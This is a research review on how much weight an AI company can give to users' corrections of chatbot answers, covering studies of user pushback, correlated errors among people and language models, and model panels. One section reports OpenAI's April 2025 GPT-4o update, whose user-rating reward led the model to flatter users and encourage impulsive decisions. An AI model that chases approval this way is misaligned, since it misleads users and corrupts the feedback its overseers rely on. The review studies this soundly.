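Once the probabilities in these examples are specified, everyone agrees that a follower who would have repeated anything adds nothing, and that one who often catches mistakes adds something. The little dispute that remains is partly about words, such as whether a blind copier can be a peer, or whether a good judge of experts is a non-discriminating reflector.

A more substantial disagreement is about what to assume when we don't know how people reached their opinions, as is usually the case with corrections. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat opinions as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Each additional person who held an opinion would then count as further evidence for it by default. Goldman answered that people who work in the same field very often share an influence, even if they haven't influenced each other,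 and that novices can know this. The same is true of people who use the same internet, so Goldman's argument is the stronger one for corrections.

According to Barnett, Lackey also rejects the milder idea that an opinion should count for less the more it depends on others. Lackey's position is hard to reconcile with the table for Beth and Chad, in which the value of Chad's agreement rises steadily as he copies less. Catching Beth's mistakes also makes his agreement more valuable. It is worth more when he always starts from her answer but catches half of her mistakes than when he copies her blindly half of the time and works alone otherwise.

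Philosophers also disagree about why independence is valuable. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) argues that groups of more autonomous experts are less likely to accept a false hypothesis because they examine it from a wider range of critical viewpoints. On this account, a company should care more about whether users tested a video's claim in different ways than about whether they all saw the same video.

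Finally, *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* observes that neither those who think numbers matter nor their critics have estimated how much dependence harms a group's judgment, and it turns to jury theorems to improve on this. The figures for Beth, Chad and the video are invented. To use the formula on real corrections, a company would need to know how often users repeat true claims and how often they repeat false ones.

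## How often users are right when they correct an AI system

All the competence figures in the examples so far were assumptions. Measuring competence would require collecting real corrections, establishing the truth in each dispute, and counting how often the user was right. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this. The closest studies used a language model to decide who was right, gave people test questions with known answers, or examined only whether feedback improved responses.

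### Objections to right and wrong answers

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, came closest to measuring directly how often users' corrections are right, using about 1,800 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. In each one, the user took a position and the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed it. A language model judged whether the chatbot was right to do so, and whether the user's next message pushed back by doubting or rejecting the reply or by insisting on the original view.

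The table shows how often users pushed back. The last two columns add the likelihood ratio of a pushback and the competence that would produce that ratio if mistaken users are as likely to speak up as users who are right.

| Chatbot's reply | Pushback if the reply was right | Pushback if it was wrong | Likelihood ratio | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
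| Challenged it | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Challenged it (second AI judge, smaller sample) | 13.8% | 26.6% | 1.9 | 0.66 |

So users objected only slightly more often to wrong replies than to correct ones. These figures are averages over many questions, so they don't give the ratio for any particular answer.

The estimates are rough. Huang hadn't planned this comparison, and the margins of error are wide. The first judge's figures for challenges are compatible with users objecting to right and wrong replies equally often. The two judges agreed only moderately about which replies were right. If the judges' mistakes were random, they would make right and wrong replies look more alike than they are, so the true ratios could be higher.

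Users objected to 19.3% of the answers that correctly challenged them, but to only 12.2% of the answers that wrongly agreed with them. A right answer that contradicts what many users believe can therefore draw more objections than a wrong answer that agrees with them. A company that compares objection rates between answers needs to know which answers contradicted something the user had said.

### Fewer errors to object to

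How often an objection is right also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Huang's overall rates suggest that the first judge found roughly a quarter of the replies wrong. If so, only about 29% of the objections to challenges and 36% of the objections to endorsements concerned a real mistake.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple questions of fact. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how 14 models respond to users who disagree with them, checked the models' first answers to 70 factual questions. Two AI judges rated about 96% of the 980 answers correct, and a manual check of 50 answers gave a similar result. If users objected to such answers with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, the highest in the table, only about 7% of their objections would be right.

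If the chatbot is right 96% of the time, a single objection is more likely right than wrong only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 96/4, or 24. A user who recognises right and wrong answers equally well would need a competence above 0.96, and so would have to be more accurate than the chatbot. If a user judges independently and is exactly as accurate as the chatbot, then when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

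The 96% applies only to those 70 questions. A chatbot that doesn't search the web will do much worse on yesterday's news, and its users will probably do much better. A company would have to estimate both figures separately for each kind of question.

### When people overrule the chatbot

Researchers don't need an AI judge when they use test questions with known answers. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Participants could submit a different answer from the chatbot's, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

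Some participants rejected right answers. On questions that GPT-4o always got right when the researchers tested it alone, participants still gave a wrong answer at the end of more than 300 conversations. The chatbot had given the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In most of them, the participant's first message differed from the wording of the question, sometimes leaving out information needed to solve it. A participant could rightly complain that the resulting answer was useless, but the complaint wouldn't show that GPT-4o gets the original question wrong.

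Other participants correctly rejected wrong answers. Some conversations ended with the right answer even on questions that the models almost never got right alone. The chatbot had supplied the answer in only about half of these conversations. In the rest, the participants found it without the chatbot's help, although some must have guessed, since they had four options to choose from.

According to Chang and colleagues, participants corrected wrong answers especially often when they worked with the weaker model, Llama. People who used Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and less accurate on 39%. People who used GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone on 15% and less accurate on 57%. Badly worded questions explain much of that loss, so the 57% doesn't measure how often people wrongly overruled GPT-4o. But the results do suggest that a better model leaves users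 fewer chances to improve on its answers.

### How users respond when a conversation goes wrong

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. They found friction in 49.7% of them, counting anything that slowed the user's progress, from a vague request to a wrong answer.

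Invented facts caused the friction in only 8.3% of those conversations, about 4% of the whole sample. Limits on what the model could do accounted for 28.5%, and vague requests on their own for 18.8%. In the largest group, 42%, a vague request led the model to misread what the user wanted. Many complaints will therefore be about misunderstandings, and a company that counted every complaint as a report of a factual error would greatly overestimate how much evidence it had.

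Shao and colleagues found that users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Potts and Sudhof found that users stayed silent far more often, but many of their failed conversations consisted of a single message or involved a response that missed the point in a way that was easy to overlook. Shao and colleagues looked for a moment of breakdown or difficulty, which is easier to find when the user reacts to it.

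An AI classifier rated the friction as productive in 76.8% of cases where users corrected a factual error and 81.5% of cases where they challenged the model's reasoning. It called friction productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output, so these figures don't measure how often users were right. A case where a user wrongly objected and then learned why the answer was right would count as productive. So might a case where the chatbot accepted a false correction, if the classifier took the new answer for an improvement.

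### Whether acting on complaints helps

Researchers can act on all the complaints without judging each one, and see whether the model improves. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tried this with two collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses that users had complained about, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint. Two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, then trained on one set of rewrites or the other.

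The researchers tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written for testing, and on 500 longer, harder requests from real users in WildBench. Higher scores are better on both, but the scales differ.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, complaint not used | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint not used | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
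| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely. If so, the training could have hurt results on WildBench even though every complaint was justified.

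Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way researchers evaluate feedback more than the feedback itself. Their filter classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. They used 1,000 complaints from that 47.9% for their tests on real conversations.

Seeing the complaint helped the smaller model more, raising the share of issues it resolved from 26% to 53%, compared with a rise from 70% to 89% for the larger model. As before, "resolved" means only that the model did what the user asked, not that the user was right. The figures are unreliable even as a measure of that, because the AI judge's agreement with human checkers was only 0.24 for the real complaints, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

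In that 70% of cases, the larger model made the change the user wanted without having seen the complaint. A model would rarely replace a true statement with the same false one the user had in mind, unless it was prone to the same error. So the figure is some evidence that many of these complaints were about real shortcomings, though it is weak evidence because agreement with human checkers was poor.

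Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the revision that used the complaint had resolved the issue. A strong AI judge comparing the two revisions should have preferred that one every time. For real complaints, it did so in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. For planted errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong, it did so in 55% and 81% of cases. The judge often favoured stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

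AI judges also did worse on the problems that models couldn't fix alone. When the larger model judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the right one in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. Studies that rely on an AI judge to decide whether users are right, including Huang's, may therefore underestimate users where their corrections would be most useful, because a user who knows something the judge doesn't will look mistaken.

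A true objection can help a model fix its answer even if it doesn't say what is wrong. In a test with planted errors, the larger model fixed 86.3% of its answers with no comment, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, and 92.8% when told what the problem was. The smaller model fixed 49%, 60% and 66%. Nobody has run the same experiment with false objections to measure how many right answers these models would change to wrong ones.

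### What users can see for themselves

A user's reaction can't contain information that the user doesn't have. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that it has cancelled a booking, and the customer sees the same message whether or not the cancellation went through. An objection is then equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A million such objections together also have a ratio of 1, and so does silence.

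In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens to a model that learns from such reactions. In 127 simulated runs of up to a year, small language models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge knew the true outcome in some runs, and in others it was a separate model that read only the simulated user's reaction.

In most of the experiments, the model shopped online for a user who knew whether the purchase was right. The user's reactions were useful here only if the judge could distinguish approval from politeness. One version of the judge counted messages like "thank you so much for trying" as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version required a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those trained on the true outcome, but they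 had lost most of their gains by day 60, perhaps because clear approval was too rare to give them much to learn from.

The last experiment used a customer-service test that recorded the outcome in a database the customer couldn't see. The judge read the customers' thanks correctly, yet about 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent. The larger of the two models completed 23% of the test tasks at the start and 4% after a month. Training on these failures can't explain all of the decline, because the same model fell to 13% when it trained only on true successes.

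Before any training, Kongsilp compared the customers' closing words with the true outcomes. In the retail tasks, the judge found clear approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so approval was about 8 times as likely after a success. In the airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval was 5 times as likely after a failure and was therefore evidence of failure. One likely reason is that in some airline tasks the agent succeeds by refusing a request that breaks the rules, and customers don't thank it for refusing. A complaint about such a refusal could be a sign that the agent did its job. These ratios are rough because they rest on only 34 approving customers.

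Real users may also be less polite than simulated ones. Shao and colleagues classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of their conversations and as polite or deferential in 6%. Blunt users might thank a chatbot less often when it fails, but they still can't report failures they can't see.

Corrections are the best evidence when users can see an answer fail, as with a command that returns an error message or a recipe link that doesn't work. Even then, users can judge only what they could see. Programmers will quickly report code that crashes, and a hundred such reports are good evidence of a fault. But programmers may be happy with code that runs and has a security hole, so even ten thousand satisfied users are poor evidence that the code is safe.

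### Specialist subjects

On specialist subjects, most users can't tell whether an answer is right, but a few can. Participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could usually spot ChatGPT's mistakes on subjects they already knew. On other subjects, some were less sure, and one relied on whether an answer was worded strangely. These are self-reports, and the participants may have overestimated how well they spot mistakes.

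*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a small fact-check of 50 conversations, in which 12 responses made factual claims and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author, and users didn't always notice them. In two cases, a user choosing between responses picked the one with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

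A company loses a lot by counting such people along with everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are specialists, who object to half of all wrong answers and 1% of right ones. The other 98% can't tell right answers from wrong ones and object to 1% of each. About 2% of users then object to a wrong answer and 1% to a right one, the same rates as in the example of the 10,000 conversations.

The overall likelihood ratio of 2 is an average over two very different groups: specialists, whose objections have a ratio of 50, and everyone else, whose objections have a ratio of 1. Specialists make about half of the objections to a wrong answer, but only one in fifty of the objections to a right one. So the company could learn more from reading a few dozen objections, to see who wrote them and what reasons they gave, than from collecting thousands more. It shouldn't simply trust people who say they are experts,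 but a specialist can often point to something it can check, such as a page in a catalogue or a clause in a law.

### Common misconceptions

Where a misconception is widespread, users' competence can fall below one half, in which case more corrections are evidence that the chatbot was right. These studies include examples of such questions, but none measured users' competence on them. In one of the 50 fact-checked conversations, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed accurate replies as propaganda.

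As with the misquoted novel, a misconception that the chatbot shares can also suppress true corrections. In one of Huang's conversations, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because from outside the fall seems to take forever and the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The AI judge considered the argument wrong, but the chatbot had endorsed it, and the user just repeated it.

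Looking up a figure doesn't always reveal that it is false. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found "zombie statistics" in some of the chatbot's responses, false figures that even reputable works such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* sometimes repeat. A careful user who checked the chatbot's figure there could conclude that it was right, and a user who gave the true figure would seem mistaken.

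Researchers could measure competence on such questions with Chang and colleagues' method. They would choose questions with popular wrong answers, have the chatbot answer some correctly and others incorrectly, and count how often people overrule it in each case. Dividing the rate for incorrect answers by the rate for correct ones would give the likelihood ratio of a correction without an AI judge.

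## How far people's errors coincide

The studies of how often users are right didn't measure how strongly their errors correlate. The nearest evidence comes from small-group experiments, widely shared false memories, and AI models, which a user may consult before objecting to an answer.

### When people see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) brought 144 students in Zurich into a laboratory in groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006 (there were 198). Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing new.

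Students who saw other people's answers moved towards them. The spread of the estimates shrank sharply, but the group's average got little or no closer to the truth. A simple identity shows how the two can come apart:

(error of the average)² + variance of the estimates = average of the individual squared errors

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so its squared error is 100. The variance of the guesses is 900, and the individual squared errors average 1,000. If the two see each other's guesses and move to 80 and 100, the average is still 90, but the variance falls to 100 and the individual squared errors average only 200. Both guesses are now closer to the truth, but someone who relies on their average is no better off. The truth was well inside the range of the guesses and is now at the edge of that range.

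In the experiment too, the true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Twelve estimates give an observer the best indication of the true value when six are too low and six are too high. When students saw others' answers, the smaller of these two groups shrank by about one estimate. These students also became more confident than those who saw nothing new. The harm was smaller on easier questions.

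Other experiments found that influence can help. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let groups of 8 to 10 students discuss each of 16 questions online for 90 seconds. The estimates converged but also became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice without a discussion didn't improve. The discussions may have helped because students could give reasons, whereas those in Zurich saw only numbers. The two studies also emphasise different results. The improvement on 12 questions was in individuals' errors, which can fall even when the group's average doesn't change. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the wider research as conflicting, and its title gives one reason: the effect depends on where the estimates start.

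Because chatbot conversations are private, users can influence one another's answers only outside them, for example in a comment thread. When they do, their replacement answers may agree more closely than their knowledge justifies. A company that sees a thousand users propose nearly the same figure therefore shouldn't take the narrow range as a sign of precision.

### One source, heard several times

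People often treat repeated reports from one source as separate confirmations. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments with 240 people in each. In the first, one group read five invented news articles, each citing a different expert. Four predicted growth in Japan's economy and one didn't. A second group read the same articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

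The table shows how much higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third group's, in this experiment and four variations on it.

| What people read | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with questions about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
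| News articles, only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Reports of a bear at a high school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four rows, the difference between the columns is not statistically significant. The result was the same among people who identified every source correctly, so it can't be explained by people overlooking the repetition. The fourth row is less certain because it covers only about half of the participants, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of six points.

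Coady's argument partly defends these readers. If four journalists choose to quote the same economist, that may be a sign that the economist is good. Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students to weaken this explanation, but they concede that readers may have thought the students picked the most persuasive source.

The bear reports show that people can discount reports that repeat the same source. When four articles all relied on one student who said there was a bear, readers were barely more convinced than by a single article. In that case, it was obvious that only one person had seen anything. Readers have less reason to ask who checked a claim about an economy or about what a chatbot got wrong.

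Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured the same mistake. Participants made an estimate from several messages, and in one version of the task the same underlying signal had influenced more than one message. The researchers scored each person from 0, for allowing fully for the overlap, to 1, for treating all the messages as independent. The median score among 47 people was 0.68. If the correct estimate was 100 and the estimate that ignored the overlap was 200, a person with that score would say 168.

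Paying participants almost twice as much hardly helped, and the median in that version was 0.65. But in a simpler version of the task, Enke and Zimmermann found a median of 0, though individuals still varied widely. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also reports that directing people's attention to the shared signal had large effects on their beliefs, and that most participants had the computational skills to get the answer right.

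Later experiments have given mixed results. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case, each with two investigators who agreed. In one case, the second investigator had read the first one's report. Participants recognised this dependence when asked about it, but the dependence had no significant effect on how likely they thought the illness or guilt was.

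The calculation should have allowed for dependence between the two reports if the second investigator relied heavily on the first. The initial probability was 10%, and one investigator was right 95% of the time and the other 80%. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 19 and by 4, which raises the probability to about 89%. If the weaker investigator merely copied the stronger one, the probability is 68%.

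By contrast, the 100 participants in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) trusted three agreeing experts less after learning that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models. People seem to do better when someone points out the common cause than when they have to account for it unprompted.

A user who sees ten videos based on one post may become as certain as if ten people had checked the claim, and so be more inclined to correct the AI. An employee who later reads a thousand of these corrections can make the same mistake by assuming that each user checked the claim independently.

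### Errors people reach alone

People can make the same error because they copied it from the same source. According to Yousif and colleagues, a 2018 study of blogs that deny climate change found that over 80% of them relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research. A reader could visit dozens of those blogs and find only that person's opinion.

The false memory of a seahorse emoji is harder to trace to a source. Emojipedia calls it a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. Some people may have picked up the idea from Reddit threads and TikTok videos about it. But duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, which suggests that people and language models might reasonably assume the emoji exists because so many other sea animals have one. Someone who has often seen the octopus and dolphin emoji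 could then "remember" a seahorse without having read about it.

Other shared memories could arise in the same way. The University of Chicago's *False Memories, explained* gives the example of the Monopoly mascot, who wears a top hat but no monocle. People may remember a monocle because it suits a rich man in a top hat. Repetition more likely explains the misquotation "Luke, I am your father" from *Star Wars*. As heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* points out, Darth Vader begins his reply with "No".

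Chatbots made the seahorse error too. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 offered a unicorn and a wave, apologised, and still insisted that the seahorse emoji exists. Google's AI Mode correctly answered that it doesn't. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first reports of such answers to October 2024 and the peak of the discussion to about a year later. By then, a user who insisted on the emoji could have got the idea from a video, a chatbot or their own memory. None of these accounts reports how many users tried to correct a chatbot that had answered correctly.

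Discarding copied corrections helps a company less when many people also make the error on their own. In the earlier example of the viral video, 58% of users backed a false correction, but 60% of those who judged alone rejected it, so discarding the copies left a majority who were right. Now suppose that a fifth of users repeat a post about the seahorse, and that 60% of the rest misremember the emoji on their own. Then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%, back the false correction. Discarding the copies lowers its support only to 60%, which is still a majority.

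The Zurich students also made shared errors before they saw one another's answers. On all six questions, the median of their first estimates was below the truth. The median was 4,000 for the number of assaults registered in Switzerland in 2006 (the true figure was 9,272) and 300 km for the length of the Swiss-Italian border (734 km). If a chatbot had given the true figures, at least half of the students would have thought them too high. Six questions, three of them about crime, are too few to show how common such errors are, but they show that keeping people apart doesn't make their errors cancel out.

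### Checking one chatbot with another

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot. If thousands of users ask the same one, it becomes their shared source. Every user who used Claude Sonnet 4 to check ChatGPT's correct answer about the seahorse could have come back with a confident false correction.

Consulting several models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options, they matched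 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

The best models may therefore be the least useful for checking one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found an even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but wrong models often outvoted those that were right.

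Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. Their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Users check A's answers against B's and object whenever the two differ.

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A is wrong, B is right | 5.4% |
| A is right, B is wrong | 5.4% |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 1.8% |
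| Both are wrong, with the same answer | 2.8% |

Users object in the first three cases. A is wrong in about 57% of them, and B's replacement is right in only 43%. These figures are the same for one user as for ten thousand if B gives them all the same answer. In the last row, B confirms A's mistake and nobody objects. That happens to 28% of A's errors, compared with about 3% if the two models' errors were independent.

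A company that asks a second model to review users' corrections has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The reviewer would then reject valid corrections of errors the two models share.

### Nine models, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven companies was worth. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct.

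The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated nine models that made errors at the same rates as the real ones, but independently. The simulation allowed for some questions being harder than others. The table compares the results for the main test, two further language tests, and a test in which the models chose the better of two chatbot responses.

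| Test | Majority if independent | Actual majority | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs in the main test and gave the right answer on 290 of them (90.9%). The odds that a unanimous answer was right were therefore 10 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for a typical model on its own. If the models had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

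More varied instructions didn't make the models more independent, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Using only one model from each company didn't make them more independent either. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60.

Some of the "errors" may not be errors, because the sentence pairs on which all nine models disagreed with the human majority had usually divided the annotators too. But that can't explain the whole result. The nine models were also worth only two votes in the last test, where the right answers didn't come from those annotators.

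### Are people more independent than models?

Kohli also estimated how many independent votes a group of people is worth. For each question, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the annotators' 100 and treated them as the votes of ten people. The ten votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models' votes.

Since the groups differ in size, the correlations are easier to compare. The figures for people in this table come from solving the effective-number formula for ρ.

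| Test | Correlation, models | Correlation, people | Most votes any number of models is worth | Most votes any number of people is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 0.39 | 0.08 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 0.35 | 0.12 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 6 |

On these figures, people are much more independent than models, yet even a million of them would be worth no more than about a dozen independent votes. But the comparison favours people, because it treats the majority answer of the same 100 annotators as correct, even when most of them are wrong. The correlation it finds between people comes only from the annotators disagreeing more on some questions than on others.

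Suppose that 80% of people give the same answer to each yes-or-no question. If the majority's answer is always treated as correct, everyone has a competence of 0.8 on every question, the correlation is zero, and a large crowd is never wrong. But if the majority is actually mistaken on one question in ten, competence on those questions is 0.2. The true correlation is then about 0.17, and even the largest crowd is equivalent to only about six independent votes.

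Treating the majority vote as the truth hardly matters for sentence pairs, since how most people understand a sentence largely determines what it means, but it matters a great deal for corrections of fact. If most people remembered a seahorse emoji, a study that did this would wrongly record the emoji as real. Kohli's figures therefore can't be used to estimate how independent users are when they correct a chatbot.

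### A bias that raters share

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows the effect of a shared bias on a large scale. Users rated whole responses rather than correcting facts, and many people tend to like a response that agrees with them. That tendency was enough for the ratings to mislead OpenAI, even if no user was wrong about any fact.

OpenAI trains its models by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts,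 fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch this. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

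The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial wouldn't have solved the problem, because more ratings average out the differences between users but not a preference they share. Suppose the new model is really 2 points worse than the old one on a 100-point scale, but flattery adds 3 points to its average rating, so it appears to be 1 point better. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 100 users per version has a margin of chance error of about 3 points, which would hide a 1-point difference. With 10,000 users per version, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points, and the company can be almost certain of a false conclusion.

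The trial and the thumbs ratings shared a weakness, because both measured whether the model pleased people. A model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well in the trial too, so the trial did little to confirm the ratings. The few expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI's published guidelines say it should. As Goldman argues, a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members depend less on each other's errors.

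This case doesn't show that a few uneasy experts should always overrule thousands of users, because OpenAI describes one launch at which testers' doubts proved justified but doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine. OpenAI responded by giving such doubts more weight. It said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good, and would add tests for flattery.

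## Telling copied corrections from independent ones

People in one crowd can agree with each other as often as people in another, but for different reasons, and those reasons affect how strong their agreement is as evidence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) argue in *The problem of dependency* that a single correlation figure hides these differences, so anyone weighing several reports has to ask how each one arose.

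### Three reasons to agree

People may share evidence, confer with one another, or share a background that shapes how they judge. Suppose three pharmacists tell a chatbot that it has stated the wrong dose of a drug. They may all have read the same leaflet, or one of them may have told the other two. Or each may have calculated the dose separately, using a rule they learned from the same teacher. The company that runs the chatbot sees the same three corrections in every case.

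Now suppose the company learns that the leaflet has a misprint. If all three pharmacists relied on it, their corrections are no longer evidence. If one knew the dose from experience and told the others, the misprint doesn't matter, but the three corrections are still only slightly stronger evidence than one. If they used their teacher's rule, the misprint doesn't matter either, but a pharmacist who trained elsewhere would be a better check than another student of the same teacher.

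A second report based on the same evidence can still add something. Pilditch and her co-authors give the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say that a storm is coming. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend passes on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, Alex's warning raises the probability of a storm to 68%. Jessie's warning raises it to 82% if she heard a different forecast, and to 76% if she heard the same one. If both heard the same forecast, Jessie's report helps only by making it less likely that Alex misheard, as with the slips in Barnett's chicken example. No number of friends who heard that forecast could therefore raise the probability above 80%.

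People seem to value independence more when they choose a source than when they use it. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch told 465 people that an investigator had blamed a warehouse fire on arson. Participants could then choose a second investigator who had seen this report or one who hadn't. They generally preferred the one who hadn't, but when they read both new reports, they changed their estimates by about the same amount for each. The experiment may understate their sensitivity to independence, because everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having seen one of them. Still, an employee who asks for independent corrections may not give them any extra weight.

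### When the report comes second-hand

The storm figures come from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which facts and reports directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact or report. Pilditch and colleagues argue that such networks can't represent ordinary social life, partly for practical reasons. A company rarely knows which users have talked to each other, the calculations become unmanageable for large networks, and the standard method doesn't allow loops, which form when two people influence each other.

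Their deeper objection involves a third friend, Danny, who has heard from Alex and Jessie and is the only one to speak to us. The network needs a table of how likely Danny is to predict a storm, given what the other two predicted. In the researchers' example, the probability is 70% if both predicted a storm, 50% if they disagreed, and 30% if neither did. If Danny predicts a storm, the network then puts the probability of one at about 57%, whether Alex and Jessie heard one forecast or two. The researchers conclude that the network can't calculate how much the dependence should matter, because someone has to build its effect into Danny's table by hand.

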